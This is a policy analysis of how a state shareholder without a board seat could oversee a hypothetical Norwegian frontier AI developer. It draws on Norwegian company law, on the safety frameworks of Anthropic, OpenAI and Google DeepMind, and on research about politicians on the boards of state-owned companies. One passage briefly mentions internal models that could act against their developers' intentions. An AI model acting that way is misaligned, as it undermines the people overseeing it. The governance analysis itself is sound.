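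## What would a state give up by having no director at a frontier AI developer?

A government that held shares in a frontier AI developer the Norwegian way would give up four things: early information, a say before options are ruled out, speed, and a vote on who becomes chief executive. A board seat would restore only part of this, because executives at today's developers make many of the most important decisions about AI models, and the board may hear of them only afterwards.

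Suppose a company called Isbre AI trains frontier models and is listed on the Oslo exchange. It has more than 200 employees, who have agreed to do without a corporate assembly. Shareholders elect six of its nine directors and the employees elect three. The state owns some of the shares and has nobody on the board.

### Who decides what at an AI developer

Norwegian company law determines who at Isbre chooses the chief executive, issues shares or approves a merger. It has no special rules for AI models, so the rows below about models also draw on the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

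| Decision | Who would normally make it at Isbre | When a shareholder would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | The board if the cost is large for the company, otherwise the chief executive | Afterwards, if at all |
| Use a new model inside the company | The chief executive | Afterwards, perhaps by weeks |
| Release a model | The chief executive, under a policy that the board has approved | Usually on release |
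| Set safety thresholds | The board | When the company publishes the new policy |
| Protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The chief executive, with the board supervising | In general terms only |
| Report a safety incident | The chief executive and staff | Afterwards, if it becomes public |
| Give a government access to a model | The chief executive, or the board for a major agreement | Afterwards, if at all |
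| Replace the chief executive | The board | Afterwards |
| Raise capital | The general meeting for new shares, the board for ordinary loans | Before a share issue that needs a vote |
| Sell the company | The general meeting for a merger, each shareholder in a takeover bid, the board for a subsidiary | Before a merger or takeover, perhaps after the sale of a subsidiary |

Shareholders have a say only in the last two rows, and even there the board can do a good deal alone. The general meeting can authorise the board in advance to issue shares. The Norwegian Government also treats the sale of subsidiaries as a matter for the company's management, as it did when Telenor sold its Myanmar subsidiary. If Isbre kept its models and researchers in a subsidiary, the board might be able to sell the most valuable part of the business without a shareholder vote, although selling nearly everything could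 conflict with the company's purpose in its articles.

Section 6-14 of the public companies Act divides the work between the board and the chief executive. In Euronext's *Norwegian Public Limited Liability Act*, an English translation from 2014, day-to-day management excludes matters that are unusual or of major importance for the company. The board would therefore decide on a training run that used a tenth of Isbre's cash, but not on a routine one. The chief executive can also decide such matters with the board's authorisation, or when waiting would cause major inconvenience, but must then tell the directors as soon as possible.

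It is harder to say whether releasing a model is a decision for the board or the chief executive. Isbre exists to release models, so each release is both routine and the most important thing the company does. The board would probably adopt a safety policy and authorise the chief executive to release any model that passes the policy's tests. Real developers do something similar.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets executives approve or reject the group's advice and has a board committee oversee their decisions. The group may recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections, but its guidance goes to the company's leadership "for final decisions", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board committee has existed since May 2024 and oversees major releases, OpenAI (2025)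 reported. It could presumably step in if it learned of a problem in time, but that is different from having to approve every release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the order of events more explicitly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether a risk report is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then promptly send their decision, the report and staff comments on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks that other companies' AI systems already pose.

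Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves some choices to "the appropriate governance function", such as whether a few trusted testers may use a model that has not been fully assessed for dangerous capabilities. A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

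Shareholders probably know least about models that a developer uses internally before release. Such a model can already do harm, particularly if it does AI research or has access to the company's systems. Google DeepMind (2025) began to extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI-research abilities. But for a model that could help someone build a weapon, its current framework requires adequate deployment safeguards only before external release. The framework's rules on protecting the model's weights apply earlier.

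When Anthropic decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. Its shareholders could therefore learn about such a model a month after the company recognised the danger, and even longer after staff began using it.

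A state with no director may also get no warning before safety thresholds change. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy, and the company publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect. By the time a shareholder objects, the old threshold may no longer apply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. Under the framework, response teams investigate incidents, and the company then determines whether a law requires it to tell the authorities. A government that regulates AI might therefore receive an incident report well before its ownership ministry heard anything. If the government kept its roles as regulator and owner apart, as Norway tries to, the regulator might not pass the report on.

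Similarly, the defence ministry could sign an agreement to use Isbre's newest model without the officials who manage the state's shares knowing about it.

### A dangerous test result ten days before release

On day 0, an internal test at Isbre shows that a new model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon. The company plans to release the model on day 10. The minister hears about the test the same day, perhaps because the chair calls the ministry, and wants a new board that will delay the release.

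Shareholders with at least one-twentieth of the share capital can demand an extraordinary general meeting. They must do so in writing and name the matter they want it to deal with. The board must then hold the meeting within a month. If the board fails to call the meeting, a shareholder can ask the district court to call it, and the court must act immediately.

The main delay is the notice period for shareholders. A listed company must give 21 days' notice according to the 2014 translation, and a more recent Chambers guide to Norwegian law also gives three weeks. If Isbre's board sent the notice on the day of the minister's demand, the meeting could take place on day 21, eleven days after the release.

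| State's share | Earliest new board if the state hears on day 0 | Earliest new board if it hears on day 10 | Can the state win the vote alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Day 21 | Day 31 | No |
| 34% | Day 21 | Day 31 | Only if less than 68% of the shares vote |
| 51% | Day 21 | Day 31 | Yes |
| 100% | Day 0 or 1 | Day 10 or 11 | Yes |

A state with 51% of the shares has to wait as long for a meeting as one with 5%, though it is more likely to win the vote. To replace the board by day 10, the minister would have had to demand the meeting on day −11, before anyone had run the test.

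With 5% of the shares, the state can force a meeting but has to persuade other shareholders to support it. With 34%, it might be able to win a vote alone if turnout is low. A general meeting needs no minimum number of shareholders present, according to guidance for private companies on Altinn, the Norwegian government's site for businesses. Removing a director takes a majority of the votes cast, but a replacement needs only more votes than any rival candidate. The state can't remove the three employee directors however many shares it has.

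Buying more shares would help only if the state did it early. The Norwegian law firm Wikborg Rein explains that since July 2023, shareholders have been able to vote only with shares they own five business days before the meeting. For a meeting on day 21, the state would have to own the shares by about day 14.

If the state owned all of Isbre, the company would no longer be listed, and the meeting could be held sooner. A private limited company normally needs only a week's notice, which would allow a meeting on day 7. A sole owner can probably skip the notice period, since there are no other shareholders to protect. The minutes of one Norwegian public company, copied by FinancialReports, record a meeting at which the only person present approved departures from the statutory notice rules. The minister could in principle hold the meeting on the afternoon of day 0 if she already had six replacements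 in mind, three women and three men.

The Act allows a listed company to shorten the notice to two weeks if shareholders can vote electronically and a two-thirds majority has agreed in advance. The agreement lasts until the next annual meeting. With the shorter notice, the state could replace Isbre's board on day 14, which is still four days too late. A reluctant board could instead use the full month and hold the meeting around day 30.

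The minister is also unlikely to hear of the problem on day 0. If the state learned of it only at its next quarterly meeting with the company, perhaps around day 90, it could not have a new board before about day 111.

The state could leave the directors in place and ask the general meeting to order them to delay the release. This would take just as long, and Isbre would have to notify every shareholder of the proposed order. The notice would in effect reveal that Isbre's unreleased model had a serious problem, which might interest anyone thinking of stealing it.

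An annual meeting that happened to fall on day 9 would probably not help either. Shareholders in a listed company must submit new agenda items 28 days before the meeting, according to *Shareholders' rights in relation to General Meetings*, a summary of the rules by the engineering company Norconsult. The state could vote against directors already up for election, but it could not add the other directors or the release to the agenda unless every shareholder agreed.

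A majority owner might be able to act faster if Isbre had a corporate assembly, even though that body separates the state from the boards of Equinor and Telenor. Shareholders elect eight members of a twelve-member assembly, and with 51% of the votes the state could have elected all eight. Two members can demand a meeting, four can demand the election of new directors, and the Act's rules for the assembly contain no fixed notice period, so the assembly could replace the board within days. But the members are not the state's representatives, so they would have to want this themselves, and someone would have to tell them about the test.

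By day 21, a new board could still withdraw a model that runs only on Isbre's own computers, although people would have had eleven days to use it. If Isbre had published the weights, the new directors could do almost nothing, because anyone might have a copy.

### What a director could do in the same ten days

A board can meet much sooner than shareholders can. The Act requires suitable notice to directors but sets no minimum number of days, so Isbre's nine directors could meet by video on day 1.

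Suppose that one of them is an official from the ministry, and that she has heard about the test. The Act gives each director several rights that she can use without anyone else's support:

- She can require the chief executive to give the board a detailed report on a specific matter.
- She can require the board to discuss it, and to do so in a meeting instead of by email.
- She can demand an inspection, which the board then has to carry out.

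She cannot delay the release alone. The board can instruct the chief executive to wait, but this takes a majority of the directors who take part, so if all nine do, she needs four colleagues to vote with her. Low attendance would not help her much, because a change also needs the votes of more than a third of the whole board, which at Isbre means at least four directors, including her. If she gets the votes, the board could stop the release on day 2, almost three weeks before the minister could replace any director.

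If she loses the vote, she can have her objection recorded in the minutes or resign, though the Act requires special grounds and reasonable notice for resignation. A sudden resignation by a government official would alert the minister and everyone else that something was wrong, even if she kept the reason to herself.

All of this depends on when she learns of the test, and the Act sets few deadlines for telling her. If the chief executive thinks the result is of major importance, he should take it to the board, and she might hear on day 1. If he thinks he can deal with it under the safety policy, she might read about it in his next monthly report, which could arrive as late as day 30. If Isbre followed Anthropic's procedure for risk reports, she would hear after the executives had decided, but this could still be useful. If they decided on day 5 and told the board on day 6, she would have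 four days to object.

A director who expected this difficulty could ask the board, months before any test, to instruct the chief executive to report within a day every result that crosses a safety threshold and every recommendation from the safety staff that executives reject. Most of the seat's value on day 0 would come from rules like these, and other directors could ask for them just as easily.

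### What each loss would cost the state

Without a director, the state would lose the most information about matters the company doesn't have to disclose publicly. It would still eventually hear about a release, a share issue or a merger, but it might never learn of a risky internal use of a model, a weakness in the protection of the weights, or a safety recommendation that executives rejected.

Published risk reports only partly fill this gap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. But the public version may leave out sensitive details. Anthropic has promised to show the full text to at least 200 employees, while a large shareholder has no similar right. At Isbre, one of the three directors elected by the employees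 might know about the test before anyone the shareholders had chosen.

Shareholders have some legal rights to information, but getting it this way is slow. At a general meeting, a shareholder can ask the directors and the chief executive about the company's finances and anything on the agenda. They can decline to answer if doing so would cause the company disproportionate harm. If the answer takes research, the company has two weeks after the meeting to provide it in writing, so a question asked at a meeting on day 21 could go unanswered until day 35.

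A shareholder can also propose an outside investigation of how the company has been run. If owners of a tenth of the capital represented at the meeting support the proposal, any shareholder can ask a court to order the investigation. Court-appointed investigators can require directors and senior employees to disclose what they know, which an ordinary owner cannot do. Because the investigation covers past conduct, it might explain a disaster well but would not prevent it.

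A say in the decision matters most before day 10, while Isbre can still postpone the release, add safeguards, train the model further, or let only a few trusted testers use it. The ministry could suggest the same things to the chair by telephone. A model that can help make a biological weapon should qualify for the exception that lets a board warn large owners early, so the state would have no say only if the board chose not to call. A government with a director would have someone in the discussion even then.

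How much the loss of speed matters depends on whether what happens in the meantime can be undone. A three-week delay matters a great deal if Isbre is about to publish a model's weights or a thief is copying them. It matters much less for a new safety threshold, which the next board can change back, or for a share issue, which usually has to wait for a general meeting anyway. A sole owner can replace the board with hardly any delay, but it still has to find out that there is a reason to do so.

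The choice of chief executive matters more at a frontier AI developer than at most companies, because developers' safety policies leave so many final decisions to that person. At Isbre, the board always makes this choice. A smaller company's articles can give this power to the shareholders' meeting, but the Act doesn't allow this for a company with more than 200 employees that has agreed to have no corporate assembly.

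A majority owner can still choose the directors who choose the chief executive, so one seat would add little to its influence. A seat would add more for a small owner. With 5% of Isbre's shares, the state has a twentieth of the votes when shareholders elect directors, but with one of the nine board seats it would have a ninth of the votes on the chief executive. One vote might also decide a close contest, since the appointment goes to whoever gets the most votes. If three candidates had four, three and two supporters, one director switching from the first to the second would change the winner.

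Directors have much of their influence over the choice of chief executive before the board votes. The Norwegian Government expects a good board to keep a succession plan and regularly check that it has well-qualified candidates. Directors who do this for several years get to know the likely successors and can help decide who joins that group. A minister who meets the chair every quarter can ask whether a plan exists, but she will probably not see the candidates' names.

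### How much one seat would add

A state director would have one vote in nine, and she might not take part in the board's work on safety. OpenAI gives that work to a committee. If Isbre did the same and left her off it, she would still have the right to demand reports, but the committee members would learn of problems before she did. A government negotiating for a board seat might do better to ask about the committee as well.

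As with the smelter closure, she also could not simply tell the minister what she knew, so on day 1 the minister would be unaware of the dangerous capability even though a state official knew about it. The official could urge the board to inform the authorities, or vote to delay the release, but she could not use her seat to get the rest of the government working on the problem. Information that stays in the boardroom does little to help a government pass laws or use emergency powers.

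Conflicts of interest would keep an official on the board out of some discussions that the state cares about most. The Act bars a director from a matter in which she, or someone closely connected to her, has a special and prominent personal or financial interest. An official does not obviously have such an interest merely because her ministry wants access to Isbre's model. But if the ministry is negotiating that access, she cannot comfortably advise both sides, so she would have to stay out of either the board's discussion or the ministry's work. The OECD would also keep her out of any regulatory decision about the company.

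A more basic limit is that management controls what the board sees. The chief executive prepares the board's business with the chair and has to give directors an adequate basis for a decision, but whoever writes the papers largely decides what is adequate. Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports, and the chief executive approves them before the board receives them. A director can demand a report on any matter she has heard of, but she can't ask about a test that nobody has mentioned. Telenor had seven people on VimpelCom's board over the years and did not prevent the bribery.

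Some procedures make it harder for managers to hide a problem. Anthropic sends the board the staff's criticism along with each risk report, so directors can see whether experts disagreed. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets an update on these reports every quarter, and hears promptly if the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. These rules would probably help a state director learn about problems more than the seat alone would, although the company's staff still decide in most cases whether a complaint is justified.

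Even complete board papers can be hard to judge. Google DeepMind says its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. OpenAI treats a one-off capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. A director who did not know this might take a reassuring test result as proof that the model was safe. A career civil servant would need technical training or good advisers, and confidentiality would limit whom she could ask.

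A board seat would be most valuable for decisions that must come to the board in advance, such as a very expensive training run, a new safety threshold or the choice of a chief executive. At Anthropic, these also include decisions to go ahead mainly because competitors' models pose similar dangers. Before voting on that, a director would get the risk report and the staff's objections, and have time to ask questions. A director who was a government official might know more than her colleagues about what those competitors were doing, particularly if her government tested their models or spied on foreign competitors, but she would probably not be allowed to tell the board.

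## What does the model protect against, and does the evidence show that it works?

A government that gives up a board seat gets information later and acts more slowly. Supporters of the general-meeting model say that in return it protects the company from political demands, competitors from a state that both makes the rules and owns one of their rivals, the minister from blame, and private investors from a dominant owner. Researchers have tested mainly the first of these claims. Their results suggest that politicians on boards are bad for state-owned companies, but few studies separate the effect of a board seat from that of state ownership itself, and there is little research on career civil servants.

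### Political direction of the business

In 1994 the economists Shleifer and Vishny argued that politicians who control a company use it for their own ends, typically by employing more people than it needs. The workers are voters, and taxpayers bear the cost. *Board Composition, Political Connections and Performance in State-Owned Enterprises* (Menozzi, Urtiaga and Vannoni, 2011) points out that state-owned companies depend more heavily on their boards because they have little to fear from bankruptcy or takeovers.

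A board seat matters in this argument because it gives a politician a vote on jobs and plants, which the minister in the smelter example did not have.

*Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a similar concern about the US government's new shareholdings. A government owner might push a company into decisions that serve national policy but harm the company's long-term finances. One could reply that the state bought the shares to serve national policy. Norway's policy is to pursue such aims openly, through a grant or a law.

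### Owner, regulator and customer at once

A government that owns part of a company also regulates its industry and may buy its products. It can favour the company in either role, and competitors will suspect favouritism even when there is none. An official on the board adds to the problem, because she has a duty to help the company succeed but works for an administration that should treat all companies alike.

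Under two of the Norwegian state's ten ownership principles, the state should keep its role as owner separate from its other roles, and its ownership should not give a company unfair advantages or disadvantages. Riksrevisjonen, the Auditor General's office, describes how some ministries apply these principles. The digitalisation ministry owns Norid, which runs Norway's internet domain names, and also administers the rules that Norid works under, so the ministry's guidelines require a formal separation between the two kinds of work. The trade and industry ministry's special instruction for banks and other financial institutions forbids the ministry to promote the interests of those it owns.

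These rules govern how ministries behave, and a ministry could break all of them without having anyone on a board. The transport ministry owns Bane NOR, the rail infrastructure company, and as the sector authority it also sends the company an annual letter of assignment, regardless of who the directors are.

A company can also benefit from political ties when the state owns none of it. Menozzi and colleagues cite a study by Cingano and Pinotti of 1,200 private Italian firms between 1985 and 1997. Firms that employed local politicians earned more revenue, especially if they supplied the public administration. They were no more productive, so the extra revenue presumably came at the expense of competitors and taxpayers.

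### Blame, liability and other investors

The model is also meant to keep blame and legal liability for the board's decisions away from the minister. The best argument that this benefits the public is that it makes clear who is responsible. The owner can replace the board when its decisions turn out badly, but if a ministry official sits on the board, the minister is judging a decision that her own ministry helped to make. Parliament can still blame the minister, as it did after the Kings Bay explosion.

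Other investors are supposed to benefit because no official can carry boardroom information to the ministry or press for unprofitable jobs at their expense. But Menozzi and colleagues summarise several studies, mainly of private companies, in which political connections helped investors. Faccio's study of 20,000 firms in 47 countries found that a company's value rose after one of its top officers or large shareholders entered politics. Goldman and colleagues found that political connections added value to major American companies in 1996–2000, and Niessen and Ruenzi found that connected German companies had better results in 2006. Private shareholders may welcome a well-connected director who brings in contracts or softer rules, in which case the people who need protection are competitors and the public.

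### What changes when the company makes AI

CSIS was writing about chips, minerals and nuclear energy. The danger of political direction looks greater at an AI developer whose model answers questions about elections, wars and the government itself. A government might want the model to praise its record, avoid a subject or refuse to help its critics. Users might never notice, since a developer can change a model's answers without announcing it. The government might also want to influence who can use the model, for instance by getting the developer to serve friendly organisations first.

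The nearest Norwegian parallel is NRK, the state-owned public broadcaster. The culture ministry's guidelines call for caution in steering arts and media companies, and for goals that respect an arm's-length principle. The ministry apparently thinks the ordinary division between owner and board needs reinforcing when a company's product is speech.

A state director at an AI developer could propose changes to the policy on what the company's AI may say, or ask executives to explain a particular answer. Her duty to the company would do little to stop her, because she could argue, perhaps sincerely, that good relations with the government help the business. Without a state director, a minister would have to make such demands publicly at the general meeting or privately to people with no duty to comply. But the general-meeting model offers little protection against a majority owner electing directors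 who share the government's outlook.

It offers even less protection against lenient regulation. Suppose a government owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion and is considering a safety rule that would reduce the company's value by 4%, or $20 billion. The government's stake would lose $2 billion whether or not it had a director on the board. Keeping officials off the board removes the conflict of interest an official would have as a director, but the government still has a financial reason to avoid the rule.

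CSIS raises this conflict between investor and regulator, with export controls as its example. The US government can face this conflict without owning shares. It allows Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in exchange for part of the revenue, so a stricter export rule would reduce the government's income.

Governments seem to favor failing companies that have political connections. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) studied 450 connected firms in 35 countries between 1997 and 2002 and found that governments were significantly more likely to bail them out than similar firms without connections. Among the rescued firms, the connected ones also had worse financial results at the time of the bailout and afterwards. A bailout differs from lax safety regulation, but both spare a company a cost that others would have to bear.

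### Politicians at Italian utilities

In the most detailed study of politicians on state company boards, Menozzi and colleagues collected information on 1,630 directors at 114 Italian gas, water and electricity companies from 1994 to 2004. Most of the companies belonged to local governments. The researchers counted a director as politically connected if he or she had held a seat in parliament or in regional, provincial or municipal government, belonged to a party, or had well-known ties to one. Politically connected directors filled an average of 5.6 of 6.1 board seats.

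After controlling for wages, capital and the previous year's workforce, the researchers found that each additional politically connected director was associated with about 2% more employees. This fits the theory that politicians use companies to create jobs. But nearly every director was a politician, so the number of politicians was almost the same as the size of the board, and larger boards were also associated with more employees. When the researchers used the share of politicians instead of their number, the association with employment was no longer statistically significant. The result may therefore reflect board size as much as political connections.

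The evidence on profits is a little better. Companies with a higher share of politicians on their boards had a lower return on invested capital, even after the researchers allowed for board size. They estimate that a company with a board made up entirely of politicians would earn a return four to five percentage points lower than one whose board was half politicians, a large difference when the average return was 6.9%. But the estimates are imprecise. The researchers mark the stronger of the two as significant at the 5% level, but its standard error implies a level closer to 10%.

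Directors classed as independent did not improve the results. Menozzi and colleagues suspect that some of them had political ties that the companies did not declare. How directors get the job matters more than whether they are classed as independent, so a government that keeps its officials off a board but fills it with party allies could expect similar trouble.

The same data gave more support to other parts of the general-meeting model. Returns rose by about one percentage point for each year after a utility became a limited company. Companies whose largest shareholder was a local government earned returns roughly five to seven points lower than those whose largest shareholder was private. The company form and the presence of private investors may matter as much as who sits on the board.

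The study is weak evidence of what one civil servant would do on a board of nine. In the study, politicians held nearly all the board seats, and its definition of "politically connected" would have excluded a career official without party ties.

### Companies after privatisation

*Political connections of newly privatized firms* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2008) covers 245 companies in 41 countries that governments privatised between 1980 and 2002. More than a third of them (87) had a politician or former politician on the board. According to Menozzi and colleagues, these connected companies had worse accounting results.

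It is hard to know what caused this. Boubakri and colleagues found that politicians were more likely to be on the board where the government had kept more shares, and that connected companies tended to have more debt and to work in regulated industries. Any of these could hold back profits by itself. Governments may also send politicians to companies that are already in difficulty. In a later study, Faccio suspected that connected firms had poor accounting results because they had been weak before they made the connection.

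In research on China, the results depend on the measure used. Fan and colleagues studied 790 partly privatised companies and found that those with politically connected chief executives did worse after privatisation. Liao and Young studied 514 privatised companies between 1999 and 2004 and found that connected chief executives were associated with higher real sales, and a remaining government shareholding with a higher market value relative to the company's assets. Both studies concern chief executives, who have far more power over a business than one director with a single vote.

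### When Italy removed some of the politicians

The best way to isolate the effect of a board seat would be to change who may sit on the boards of some state companies without changing their ownership. Italy did something close to this. From 2012, new laws required majority state-owned companies to have more women on their boards and barred people who had held political office nearby in the previous two years from executive posts in those companies. Companies in which public bodies owned only a minority were exempt.

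Baltrunaite, Cannella and colleagues (2021), in *Board composition and performance of state-owned enterprises*, compared about 3,500 majority-owned companies with about 3,100 minority-owned ones from 2008 to 2018. The boards of the two groups had followed similar trends before the reforms. Afterwards, relative to the minority-owned group, the majority-owned companies saw these average changes:

| Measure | Change after the reforms |
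|---|---|
| Share of directors who were former politicians | Down about 2 percentage points |
| Share of women directors | Up about 4 percentage points |
| Profit relative to assets | Up about 1 percentage point |
| Debt relative to the company's size | Down about 1 percentage point |
| Labour productivity | No clear change |

Public services also improved somewhat more in the places and industries where majority-owned companies had a larger role. This matters because a state company could raise its profits by serving people worse.

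These results offer some support for having fewer politicians on boards, but the two reforms came almost together, and the gender quota changed more seats. The number of politicians fell by one for every 50 board seats, or about one for every dozen companies. So small a change probably doesn't explain most of the rise in profits. Baltrunaite and colleagues found that the new directors were also younger and, by their measure, more talented than those they replaced. Perhaps any rule that forces owners to look beyond their usual candidates would help.

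### Do Norway's own companies do better?

In the 1990s, private Norwegian companies did significantly better overall than state companies in markets where the two competed, according to *The Inferior Performance of State Owned Enterprises* by Goldeng, Grünfeld and Benito (a later version was published in 2008 as *The Performance Differential between Private and State Owned Enterprises*). The paper used data on all registered Norwegian companies in that decade and compared their return on assets and their costs relative to sales. If keeping officials off boards solved the problem of political interference, state companies might be expected to perform about as well as private ones.

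This evidence concerns state ownership in general and can't isolate the effect of board seats. By the 1990s Norway had restricted officials' board service for two decades, so most of the state companies in the data presumably had no ministry official on the board. They still did worse than private ones, which suggests that removing officials is not enough to make a state company perform like a private one. The gap might have been wider or narrower with officials on the boards, but there was no comparable group of Norwegian companies with officials on their boards to test this.

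The study also covers a period before the first ownership white paper of 2002, when the state had not yet set out its expectations and division of roles in a single policy. Its age is a weakness because much of today's system came later.

More recent work suggests that the owner's politics still matter. Esade's *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance* describes research by Ruth Aguilera, a professor at the Spanish business school, who found that state-owned companies had better financial results under right-leaning governments and institutions. Such governments may interfere less, or they may ask their companies for profit where others ask for jobs and services. In the second case, companies under other governments earn less partly because they provide things voters wanted.

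A convincing test would compare similar companies with the same state shareholding, some with an official on the board and some without, over many years. Finland's recent appointments come close to this, but they involve only a few companies, and the collapse of Uniper outweighs every other influence on the largest company's results.

### What the Auditor General found

In November 2025 Riksrevisjonen reported on how ministries do the owner's work between general meetings. It rated two parts of that work "not satisfactory", the mildest of its three grades of criticism.

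The first criticism concerned the state's expectations of its companies. In the ownership report for 2023, companies graded themselves on each of the 13 headings. The auditors picked the four headings with the weakest grades and found 50 companies that said they met at least one of them only partly or to a small extent. The auditors then asked ten ministries what they had done about this and what the results were.

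The ministries' answers varied. The trade and industry ministry explained which expectations mattered for most of its companies, but not how well the companies met them. The culture ministry said its companies met the state's expectations and that many had graded themselves too strictly. The climate ministry agreed that Kings Bay, the former coal company whose mine exploded in 1962, only partly met the expectations on responsible business and climate, because the company had looked at its own operations but not at its suppliers.

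By then the government had dropped the table of grades from its newest ownership report, saying that companies had understood the categories differently and the results could mislead. The public then had neither the companies' assessment nor the ministries'. Riksrevisjonen thought that ministries should form their own view of each company and publish comparable information about it.

The second criticism was about written guidelines. The state's financial rules require each ministry to have guidelines for its work as an owner, adapted to the companies and their risks. The auditors found that most companies had no guidelines adapted to them, and that many guidelines were old. These are some of the dates as they stood on 1 March 2025:

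| Ministry | Companies covered | Guidelines last changed |
|---|---|---|
| Education and research | Simula and UNIS, in research and higher education | 2007 |
| Health | The four regional health authorities | 2008 |
| Energy | Gassco, Gassnova and Statnett | 2010 |
| Trade and industry | 27 companies, with separate rules for financial institutions | 2017 |
| Digitalisation | Norid | 2024 |

Parliament had dealt with three ownership white papers since the trade and industry ministry last updated its general guidelines.

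Not all the ministers accepted the criticism. Cecilie Myrseth, the trade and industry minister, objected that the auditors had asked how ministries followed up their companies and then criticised the ministries for not publishing their assessments. She has a point. Riksrevisjonen did not say whether the follow-up had worked, so the audit does not show whether the ministries are good owners.

Myrseth also argued that publishing the assessments would do harm. If the state announced that a listed company lacked a clear strategy, it could reduce the company's value, and a public "report card" would make it harder to talk openly with a board. She accepted that the ministry could publish more facts about results in some areas. Riksrevisjonen replied that ministries could say more without harming the companies. This seems right at least for the theatres and research institutes, which have no share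 price to protect.

Myrseth and the fisheries minister wrote that one general set of guidelines was enough because the same ownership policy applies to every company, and officials adapt it in practice. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that the mandates for Folketrygdfondet, which manages a state pension fund, already served as guidelines. The education ministry promised to consider changes. Several ministries, including trade and industry, were already revising their guidelines, and the transport and culture ministries finished theirs in 2025.

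On 10 February 2026, Parliament's scrutiny committee agreed with the auditors on both points, without dissent, in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Riksrevisjonens årlige rapport*.

### Pressure that needs no seat

The main objection to the model is that a government can pressure a company without a seat on its board. A minister can call the chief executive, hint at a new regulation or delay a contract. The US government owns 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, but it has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. CSIS still considers it unclear how much influence the Commerce Department might have.

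Research on France suggests that politicians can have considerable influence over a company without a director on its board, if its chief executive understands them. Bertrand and colleagues studied companies listed in Paris between 1992 and 2003. According to Menozzi and colleagues, those with politically connected chief executives created more jobs, or closed fewer plants, in areas where elections were close. In return, these companies got better access to subsidies and paid lower local taxes, but overall they were slightly less profitable. In Norway, politicians influenced Norsk Hydro's salmon business in much the same way, with no official on the board.

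The best reply is that a board can more easily refuse a minister on the telephone than a colleague with a vote. If the minister wants the board to do more than listen, she has to defend her demand in public at a general meeting. Much of her power to threaten the company comes from regulation and public contracts, so she would have it even if the state owned no shares.

This reply works better for formal orders than for quiet requests. A chief executive who depends on the government for permits may not feel free to refuse a request, even if the law allows it. Outsiders cannot easily check what passes between a Norwegian ministry and a company, because the government insists on keeping the owner dialogue confidential. Myrseth gives serious reasons for this secrecy, but it would also hide any improper pressure. At an AI developer, where a minister might ask for a change in what a model says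 about the government, publishing a record of contacts would probably protect the public more than keeping the government off the board.

### Does distance let managers off the hook?

The opposite objection is that the state stays too far from the company. Voters elect a parliament, parliament holds a minister to account, and the minister can give orders to an agency. When the state turns the agency into a company, the minister loses that power. In Norwegian local government, moving public services into companies has raised concerns about accountability. *Corporate governance and democratic accountability* (Klausen and Winsvold, 2019) studies this problem in companies owned by those governments.

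In November 2022, St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim began using Helseplattformen, an electronic health record system for hospitals and municipalities in central Norway. The hospital belongs to a regional health authority that the Norwegian state owns outright. People working on the system knew of serious faults before the rollout, but nobody had reported them up the chain of command. Riksrevisjonen concluded that the rollout had threatened patients' safety and gave it the harshest of its three grades.

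Parliament can also be left uninformed about what a company is doing. In 2001 it required the railway agency to put any commercial use of its spare telecoms capacity into a separate limited company. Bane NOR took over the network in 2016 and has rented out spare capacity itself since 2020. The transport ministry believed that the old restriction no longer applied, but did not tell parliament. The minister has now promised to inform parliament.

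Defenders of the model can answer that the Norwegian Government wants to be an active owner even though it stays off the board. The departure of Telenor's chair in 2015 showed that a minister with no representative on the board can still hold the chair to account once she has the facts.

Politicians on the board may also make accountability worse. Bergh, Erlingsson and colleagues (2019), in *Municipally Owned Enterprises as Danger Zones for Corruption*, mapped the networks around 223 companies owned by Swedish municipalities. They worry about politicians who have "feet in two camps", because a councillor who also helps run a company has to supervise herself. Cao and colleagues, cited by Menozzi and colleagues, found that listed Chinese companies were less likely to replace a politically connected chief executive, especially when the company was doing badly. Baltrunaite and colleagues cite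 Klausen and Winsvold for the view that banning politicians from running state-owned companies makes those companies more accountable.

An owner that stays off the board must therefore ask good questions and act on the answers. The health ministry could demand far more information from a wholly owned health authority than any ministry can from Telenor. The warnings about Helseplattformen still did not reach the ministry, and an official on the authority's board might well have missed them too.

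## How much would a state's vote count at an American AI developer?

A government's vote would count for much less at OpenAI or Anthropic than the Norwegian state's vote does at Equinor. Norway can do without board seats because its votes help decide who the directors are. At OpenAI a charity appoints the directors, and at Anthropic a trust elects most of them, whatever the other shareholders want. Both companies are also Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives shareholders fewer ways to act against a board's wishes than Norwegian law does.

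### Proposals for a public stake

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026), AI developers faced growing scrutiny in Washington at the time over the misuse of their models and over whether Americans would share in their profits. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the proposed gift at 1% to 5% and reports that the company had been talking to White House officials for more than a year.

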